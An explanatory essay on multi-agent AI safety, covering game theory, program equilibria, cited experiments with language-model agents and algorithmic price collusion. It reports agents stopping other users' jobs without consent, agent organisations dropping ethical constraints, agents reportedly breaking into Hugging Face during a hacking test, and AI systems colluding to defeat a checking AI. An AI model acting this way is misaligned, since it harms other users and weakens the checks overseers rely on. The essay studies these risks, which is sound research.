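# Why multi-agent AI safety needs economics, game theory, psychology and cybersecurity

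## What multi-agent AI safety studies, and why one discipline is not enough

Multi-agent AI safety studies harm that arises when AI systems interact. Most AI safety research examines one system at a time to see whether it refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth and does what its user wants. Researchers can test for these behaviors with a single model and a set of prompts. But people increasingly give AI systems work on shared resources, such as a codebase, a calendar or a budget, where they encounter other people's systems. Some of the resulting problems occur even though none of the systems is faulty, so testing a single system won't reveal them.

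### Agents, principals and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools (a browser, a code editor, a payment account) with limited supervision. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent in this sense, but the same model is one when told to find and book a flight. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the border is blurry. Their survey, which the Cooperative AI Foundation organised, supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

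An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, as an estate agent acts for the owner of a house. An agent is aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Some writers call a system aligned only if what it does is also good. The first sense matters for everything that follows, because it counts an agent as perfectly aligned even if it serves its principal at everyone else's expense.

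A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. The agents don't have to communicate or even know about each other. For example, two agents bidding in the same auction form a multi-agent system. A company that splits a programming job among ten agents runs a multi-agent system with one principal, the party the agents act for. If the agents act for different principals, the system is a multi-principal setting. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes most current systems as teams under a single principal and multi-principal settings as just beginning to appear.

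Multi-agent AI safety covers only some of the failures that occur among multiple agents. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Some unexpected behaviour, including scheming against the user, comes from the coupling of one agent with its tools and memory. Other behaviour comes from agents communicating with, imitating and influencing one another, in pairs, groups or whole populations.

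### Two faithful agents and a bad result

Suppose two research groups share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that submits its jobs overnight. Each agent can cooperate by keeping to a fair share of the cluster, or defect by flooding the queue. The numbers below give the value of the finished work to each group, with the first group's value listed first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
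|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first agent does not know what the other will do, but defecting is better for its principal either way. If the other cooperates, defecting brings its principal 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. The second agent faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and each group gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

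Neither agent malfunctioned or disobeyed. Each did the best it could for its principal given what the other did, and would have served it worse by holding back. Making the agents more aligned, in the narrow sense of serving their own principals, would therefore not solve the problem.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If both agents defect, one that switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defecting raises its payoff from 3 to 5. The two outcomes in which only one agent defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperating agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes from which the agents could move to another without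 making either principal worse off.

In this deliberately simple example, the agents choose once, cannot make binding promises and never meet again. Changing any of these conditions can change the prediction. The numbers also have to include everything the principals care about. If a group cared about its neighbour losing a night of work, its numbers would be different and there might be no dilemma. A single agent serving both groups equally would pick the outcome that gives each group 3, because the total of 6 is higher than 5 or 2, so the loss appears only when the two principals have separate agents.

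### What happens when real models meet

AI agents can cause a loss even when their interests don't compete. Hammond and colleagues showed this in a driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. They trained one copy further on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers in the experiment pull to the left. A separate model described in words simulated scenes of an ambulance coming up behind traffic on a two-lane road. Each driving model then chose a single move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the American-trained and Indian-trained models together failed in 31 of 40.

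Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a good rule. "Everyone pulls right" and "everyone pulls left" are both equilibria, but the models had no time to agree on one. The experiment is only modest evidence. Hammond and colleagues call it simple and note that it may not reflect real driving, with its complex sensors and continuous control. They also report no runs in which both models had learned the same country's rules, so we cannot tell how much of the failure came from the clash of rules and how much from the extra training. The models are also several generations old.

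Even recent models do worse when each works for a different person than when one serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users want something from one shared resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. The team achieved 30% when its agents could message each other and 7% when they could not.

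The prisoner's dilemma suggests that agents will scramble for the budget, and some did. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Surprisingly, runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't. But much of the trouble was of a different kind. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Lower participation was associated with lower scores, and spending on jobs that never finished was associated with them more strongly. A game theorist working from the payoff table would have looked for agents competing for the budget and could easily have missed the ones that did nothing.

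The loss is also avoidable. In another set of scenarios, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic and then rebook the patients they displaced. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three standing instructions: do not put an urgent patient off with an alternative, act on information even if it arrives through another caller, and book before ending the call. The success rate for teams of Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the remedies that worked differed between environments. For the shared budget, the successful remedy was a team leader instructed to rank the jobs by value.

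These problems can arise even when the agents share a principal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks both to a single agent and to an "organisation" of agents that ran on the same model. Ten were consultancy briefs that included a temptation to act unethically. One asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals but complied less with the published code of conduct on which Anthropic trains its models. On a seven-point ethics scale, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed every case in which an agent had refused the task, so refusals explain only part of it. Human raters who did not know which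 proposals came from organisations also rated those proposals as less ethical.

The transcripts suggest that it arose because managing agents split each task into pieces, and ethical constraints that weren't written into the pieces were lost. Some agents objected by e-mail, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them.

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", which leaves room for exceptions. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consultancy briefs shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly vanished on one of the two software tasks, but stayed as large as before on the other, a news recommender that could win readers by promoting misinformation. GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Better training of individual models can evidently carry over to the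 group, but nobody can yet predict when it will. According to the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing the order in which agents act can also produce large swings in the outcome, although every agent has the same instructions to be fair.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such experiments and points out that none showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned before they interacted. The group failures may have come from the interaction of aligned agents, or from small flaws in the agents that appeared only when they interacted. Showing that perfectly aligned agents can still fail as a group requires a theoretical argument, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

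*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe on every possible input when it runs alone. It counts a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever calls a program from a forbidden set. The proof constructs pairs of agents that can send each other numbers, and the matching pairs have this property. Seen from outside, such a pair is a single, bigger agent. That is a reason to test the whole system that people will use rather than infer its safety from tests of the parts.

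### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways a multi-agent system can fail by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act compatibly, as with the two driving models. Conflict is the failure of agents with different but overlapping goals to reach an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. This definition is much broader than the everyday one, covering wars and lawsuits but also the two research groups with their cluster, and an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The standard example is competing sellers who together keep prices high, but safety researchers are especially interested in an AI system that colludes with the AI system meant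 to check its work.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because their goals work against the result people want. Some cases don't fit these categories neatly. The idle teams in the budget experiment hardly acted against anyone, but their failure counts as conflict because they had different goals.

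The survey identifies seven risk factors behind these failures, conditions that can cause trouble largely regardless of what the agents want. Information asymmetries occur when one agent knows something another does not. The owner of a sound used car, for example, may fail to sell it because the buyer cannot tell it from a bad one. Network effects mean that small changes in a group's members, or in the links between them, can change how the whole group behaves. In one test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Selection pressures favour some traits over others during and after training, as when developers reward agents for beating their rivals and get spiteful agents. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to each other. In 2011, two simple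 pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

Problems of commitment and trust arise when parties cannot bind themselves to a promise and so miss out on deals that would benefit them all. But the ability to make binding promises also lets a party make binding threats. Emergent agency occurs when a group develops abilities or goals that no member has, as when a colony of termites builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues concede that this factor is speculative for advanced AI agents, and it is the only one for which they offer no case study. The last factor, multi-agent security, concerns attacks and weaknesses that exist because there are many connected agents.

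The factors overlap, and several can contribute to the same failure. Private information may start a dispute, mutual reactions may escalate it, and lack of trust may keep it from ending. Almost none of these factors is new. The table lists the question that each failure and risk factor raises, and the fields where people studied it before AI agents existed.

| Failure or risk factor | Question it raises | Disciplines that already study it |
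|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | How do parties with one goal settle on one of several workable conventions? | Game theory, distributed systems |
| Conflict | Why do parties miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none? | Game theory, political science |
| Collusion | When do rivals who ought to compete act together, and how can an outsider tell? | Economics, competition law |
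| Information asymmetries | How can a party make private knowledge believable? | Economics, game theory |
| Network effects | How do errors spread through connected parts? | Complex systems |
| Selection pressures | Which traits spread when success decides what gets copied? | Evolutionary theory, psychology |
| Destabilising dynamics | When does mutual adjustment run out of control? | Complex systems, finance |
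| Commitment and trust | What makes a promise or a threat credible? | Game theory, contract law |
| Emergent agency | When does a group do what no member can do or intends? | Biology, psychology of groups |
| Multi-agent security | Who might attack, by what route, and how far would the damage travel? | Cybersecurity, distributed systems |

### The argument for outside expertise

The table suggests an argument, and it is worth writing out because its steps are not equally strong.

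1. Some harm from AI agents arises from their interaction, and work on one agent at a time will neither reveal nor prevent all of it.
2. This harm raises questions that other disciplines have long studied in people, firms and computer networks.
3. No single discipline covers all of those questions.
4. What the disciplines know about people, firms and networks carries over to AI agents.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants to prevent the harm should draw on several disciplines.

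The claim about interaction is well supported. The dilemma and the proof show that faultless parts can make a bad whole, and the experiments show that current models produce something at least very like it. The coordinator's good results might be a reason for people to share one agent, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as a partial solution. But this would still require an outside discipline, because the agent would have to weigh its principals' wishes against each other. That is the subject of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The principals would also have to agree to share, which two competing firms probably would not.

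The weakest premise is that the knowledge carries over to AI agents. Economists and game theorists built their results around people and firms, and AI agents differ from both in ways that affect those results. A developer can run the same model in millions of copies, so an agent may well face another agent very like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could then reason that the other will choose whatever it chooses, so cooperating will bring 3 and defecting 1. Some decision theorists defend that reasoning and others reject it, but a firm rarely has a chance to use it. Agents are also made of code, which other agents might in principle read before deciding whether to trust them. An agent could commit itself to erasing a secret, which no human negotiator can do. A similar difficulty arises in law. Lawyers distinguish sellers who talk to each other from sellers who only watch each other's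 prices, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will hold among agents whose communication looks nothing like ours.

Language models do, however, learn from human writing and pick up some human biases. Shen and colleagues saw reviewing agents approve work they had barely checked, as though safety were somebody else's job, and they compare this to the diffusion of responsibility that social psychologists observe in groups of people. The idle agents in the budget experiment look like another example. But similar behavior in agents and people can have different causes, and may then need different remedies. For example, three lines of instruction took the clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, whereas short written instructions rarely improve human teams that much.

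The case for using several disciplines may not need so strong a premise. It would be enough if the older disciplines supplied good questions, ways of measuring, and a list of failures to look for, and researchers then retested every finding on AI agents. The case would hold even if many of the particular results did not transfer. The retesting would be a lot of work, and it would need people who understand both the original result and the agents.

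Economics, game theory, psychology and cybersecurity are only some of the disciplines that multi-agent AI safety needs. Hammond and colleagues also draw on the study of complex systems for feedback loops and sudden shifts, on evolutionary theory for the traits that competition breeds, and on distributed systems engineering for networks that have to keep working when some of their parts fail. They include ethics because small unfairnesses in separate systems can add up against the same people, and law because agents may cause harm that their developers and users neither intended nor could reasonably have expected. Such harm may leave no one liable, and lawyers and legislators need to decide who should pay for it.

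## Game theory and the prediction of strategic behaviour

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To use it, an analyst must specify who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when it chooses, and how much each values every possible outcome. The analyst then works out which combinations of choices are stable, usually by looking for equilibria.

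If the players want what the payoffs describe and each responds well to the others, game theory predicts that they will end up at an equilibrium. The mathematics can't establish whether a given set of players meets those conditions, and finding this out is the hard part of applying the prediction to AI agents.

When the conditions do hold, the answer can be far from obvious. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each supply one half of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The whole service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality half, which the agents split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 brings 9. The same incentive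 exists at every level above 0. At 0, each agent gets 2, and neither can gain by raising its quality alone. So the only equilibrium is the worst possible service, although both agents care about its quality. The result is the same on a scale from 0 to 7,000, where a bonus of 4 is relatively tiny. Game theorists call this game the traveler's dilemma.

### When the agents meet again

The prisoner's dilemma changes if the same agents face it repeatedly. Suppose the two agents that share a computing cluster face the same payoffs every night: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects. After each night, they meet again the next night with probability p. Suppose also that each agent plays the grim trigger strategy, which means it cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

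An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

An agent that defects tonight gets 5 now and 1 on every later night, for an expected total of

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is quick to check. An agent that defects gains 2 tonight and loses 2 on every later night, so it does better by defecting unless the expected number of later nights is at least 1. At p = 0.5, that number is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is 1.

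The threat is also believable. Once both agents are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping alone, so each has a reason to carry out the punishment. But the threat works only if the agents don't know which night is the last. If they did, both would defect on that night, since no punishment could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting the night before, and so on back to the first night.

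Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, so repetition cannot sustain cooperation in them. They also describe a model in which agents on a social network learn of each other's defections through their neighbours. As the conditions for cooperation gradually worsened, the set of agents that could sustain it went suddenly from everyone to no one. A designer who relied on repetition might therefore get little warning before it stopped working.

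### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any value of p, because if one agent defects every night whatever happens, the other can do no better than to defect every night too.

The repeated game has many other equilibria. Suppose A's agent floods the queue every third night and B's agent puts up with it. Over three nights A gets 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 and B gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. B's average of 2 a night is still better than the 1 it would get if cooperation broke down, so this arrangement is also stable if p is high enough. More generally, a family of results called the folk theorem shows that if the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, so long as each player gets more than it could secure with everyone else working against it.

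Problems arise when the agents expect different equilibria. Suppose A's agent expects to flood the queue every third night, while B's agent uses the grim trigger and expects full cooperation. On the third night B's agent treats the flooding as a betrayal and stops cooperating, so both groups get 1 a night from then on. Each agent's strategy is sensible against the right partner, as with the driving models that had learned different countries' rules.

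Conitzer and Oesterheld call the choice among equilibria an important and understudied problem. An economist who only wants to forecast behaviour can list all the equilibria, but someone who builds agents has to get them to play the same one, preferably a good one. Each principal may favour the equilibrium that is slightly better for itself. Leaving the choice to training hasn't worked well. In the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld review, agents with standard learning algorithms tended to settle on mutual defection even where cooperative equilibria existed.

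### What changes when the players are software

Everything so far also applies to people and firms. But software can do some things that people can't, and several of these change the game itself.

A program can play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and the argument for cooperating with an exact copy also covers near-copies. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. If an agent believes the other will match its choice with probability r, cooperating brings 3r on average and defecting brings r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating then looks better whenever r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it, so it recommends cooperating above that threshold. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and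 it recommends defecting whatever r is, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether agents should follow causal or evidential decision theory, and the answer could matter whenever two customers of the same company have their assistants negotiate. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite some learning methods that produce causal agents and others that produce evidential ones, so a developer's choice of training method may determine which kind an assistant is, even if the developer never considers the question.

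One program can run another to see what it would do. Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this to a game in which one player can send $10 to a second, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. A selfish recipient would keep all $30, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. But if the sender can simulate the recipient first, a recipient holding $30 can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, returning $15 persuades the sender to send the real money. How much the recipient should return depends on how likely it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to work that out.

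Programs can also read each other's code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this by having each principal submit a program to a shared computer. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, both get 3. A principal that submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once. The paper also proves that programs of this sort can support almost the same wide range of payoffs as endless repetition, which brings back the problem of choosing among them.

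His program is also fragile. If one principal's copy contains an extra blank line, both defect. Researchers have found two ways around this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Earlier researchers proved that two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

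The other way is for a program to simulate its opponent. One program that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates 1% of the time without running a simulation. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which runs its own simulation, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and every level above copies it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer favour this approach because it treats programs that behave the same way identically, however differently they are written.

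Large language models fit all of these schemes poorly, because nobody can predict what a neural network will do by reading its weights. One workaround is to have the model write a short program that plays on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, and models wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

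Duclaux and colleagues instead study agents that know only a little about each other, such as which company made them. Their programs receive a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, giving the programs more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that survived in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

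Information that lets two agents trust each other is desirable only if we want them to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues consider safety schemes in which one AI system checks another. In these schemes, cooperation between the two is collusion, and the same information helps them defeat the check.

### Promises and threats

Reading each other's code matters because it lets agents prove what they will do. A contract is similar, since each party binds itself only if the other does. But conditional promises can hurt people outside the deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no customers from the others, so all of them can charge what a monopolist would.

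The ability to commit also makes threats work. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if they crash. If one driver can prove that it cannot swerve, the other does best to swerve. An agent with verifiable code could offer that proof, but if both agents commit to going straight at the same time, they crash.

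Human threats often fail because nobody believes the person would carry them out. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium in game theory, rules out threats a player wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests that this concept may be too narrow for AI systems that can commit credibly. An analyst who used it could miss threats that software makes believable.

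Commitment can also remove dangers step by step. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which agents take turns committing to lines of code that rule out some of their own options. Each agent checks the other's step before taking its next one. The steps must be ordered so that no agent is ever better off stopping halfway, and it is not always possible to find such an order.

### What language models do in these games

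All of this is about agents that pursue their payoffs competently. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models behave in 1,535 scenarios. The scenarios were based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that then had 1,612 usable entries. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving several parties acting strategically, and matched each to one or more of six simple games. It then wrote a story for each match, with numerical payoffs that the model under test did not normally see. It also graded the stories for realism and for fit with the intended game, and the researchers kept the 85% that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

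In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, and a rival state faces the same choice. The model advises each side separately, and the researchers then combine the two recommendations. The table shows how often the combined choices produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
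| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and both suffer most if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if the other cooperates too | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both must pick the same option, but they prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
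| No conflict | Nothing; one option is best for everyone | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best outcome 61% of the time, but results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 76% overall, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 63%.

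The other 39% are not necessarily failures. An adviser that tells the minister to press ahead may be serving its principal faithfully, which is alignment in the narrow sense. A high score also has a drawback. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, results fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

One weakness of the method is that a single model sorted the risks, wrote the stories and graded them, so the benchmark reflects how that model portrays a dilemma. As a partial check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26. A mechanical check found the right order of payoffs in all but five of the 1,535 scenarios. Another weakness is that every scenario is a single meeting between two parties in the same position, and the tested models only give advice.

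The models' choices depended on how the games were presented. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points and raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs remained, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the share of best outcomes in the coordination game by 10.5 points, because some models had been picking whichever option came first.

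Cobben and colleagues also added text describing arrangements that might help, such as a trusted mediator who recommends an action to each side. The mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models that heard the other side would swerve often went straight. Going straight is the right response to a driver who will swerve, but when both sides reason this way, they crash.

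*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In games played only once, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. This included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had chosen the cooperative action in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories in GT-HarmBench. Neither result can be the model's "true" tendency to cooperate, because it was giving advice about a story in GT-HarmBench and playing under instructions to maximise its points in *CoopEval*.

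On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 100 the payoff from universal cooperation, the models scored 7 in single meetings and 59 when they met the same partner repeatedly. They scored only 23 to 32 when they met a new partner each time and could see its record, and 80 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, visible records and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium. Equilibrium analysis identifies which outcomes can be stable, but here it gave no reason to expect such different scores.

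Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, trying 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This made little difference when models met the same partner, but that isn't strong evidence that the models ignore the future. With the payoffs used, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so cooperation was an equilibrium at all three values. A run below the threshold, at 0.3 for example, would have been a better test. When partners changed, the models cooperated more as the chance of another round fell, which is the reverse of what the incentives would suggest.

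### Does equilibrium analysis fit language models?

In WIRED, the computer scientist Zico Kolter has called for a new kind of game theory for AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld also want new foundations, but mainly because software can copy, simulate and read itself. They still assume that agents have goals and pursue them well. The experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether a language model has anything like a payoff.

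*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) states that developers build AI systems to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, which is also how economists describe their agents, so the standard economic models ought to fit. But it adds that the way developers build these systems can also make an agent behave differently from what economic theory predicts.

Some of the evidence that models depart from game-theoretic predictions is weaker than it looks. Picking the first option in a coordination game is a good strategy if both players see the options in the same order. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons but defects when given a table of numbers may be taking account of the civilians, who appear in the story but not in the table. Other evidence is harder to explain away. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o worked out that one action was best whatever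 the other players did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When partners changed each round, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

We can always invent payoffs that fit a model's behaviour if we let its preferences depend on the wording of the prompt. But those payoffs would not help us predict what the model will do under the next prompt, which is what we need them for.

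The best defence of equilibrium analysis is that it can help check whether a safety measure would still work with more capable models, even if it can't predict how today's models behave. AISI justifies its interest in game theory by arguing that alignment methods are more likely to hold up as capabilities improve if researchers treat AI agents as strategic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals, asks for methods that work even when each agent selfishly pursues its own goals. The foundation is especially interested in methods that form an equilibrium if everyone adopts them and still work if some don't.

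A simulation by Tewolde and colleagues gives some support for expecting agents to become more like the self-interested players in game theory textbooks. In it, users keep switching to the models that score higher. When agents met only once, GPT-4o, which occasionally cooperated, died out, and the average score fell from 7 to 2. When they met repeatedly, the average rose from 59 to 99, because models that cooperated with each other scored higher. A safety measure that works only because current models are nice could therefore fail as users choose better performers, while one that gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate could become more effective. The simulation covered only six models and simple games, but the mechanism is plausible wherever users can compare results and switch.

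However, agents can do much worse than equilibrium, so calling this a worst-case check overstates it. A crash in chicken, the blocked ambulance and a team of agents that never start work are not equilibria. The check also covers only the actions the analyst listed, and AISI warns that future models may have capabilities nobody anticipated.

Agents that help each other can be a worse case than selfish ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An analyst who treated each agent as a separate player pursuing its own score would have been unlikely to predict that. The behaviour makes more sense if the agents shared a goal, in which case the analyst's model had the wrong players and the wrong payoffs.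 Anyone who relies on AI systems to monitor each other should therefore test the arrangement separately with selfish agents and with agents that help each other.

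## Economics and the design of markets and rules

Game theorists usually take the rules of a game as given and work out what the players will do. Economists do this too, and they can compare their predictions with real markets, where automated sellers and traders have competed for years. They also look for rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome, which they call mechanism design. Whether such rules work depends on how participants behave, so this section covers markets before rules.

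### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the firms competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each firm would earn about 0.22. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 from each. But if one firm charges 1.93 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the firm that cut its price earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.20. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high, so customers are better off when the firms defect.

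The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. A situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that made 225 rows. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one. After each period it updated the cell it had just used:

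new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and δ is the weight on the future. The last term makes collusion possible, because a price cut that brings a high profit today can still get a low estimate if it leads to both firms charging low prices.

Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate except through their prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices a little below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. On average, they gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. The effect weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

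Many economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes those who cut them. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They said this matters because owners in a real market would probably replace programs that charge too much because they have learned badly, while programs that collude because it is profitable would last.

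### Punishment or unfinished learning?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) challenged this conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off the learning before running any tests, and got the same high prices. They also got the same response when they forced one program to cut its price. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices then returned to their old pattern. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs too. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so any disturbance would have looked like a punishment followed by forgiveness.

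They also calculated the most profitable way to play against each program. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one program could have gained by switching to such a plan. The programs kept prices high because they never tried the more profitable alternatives.

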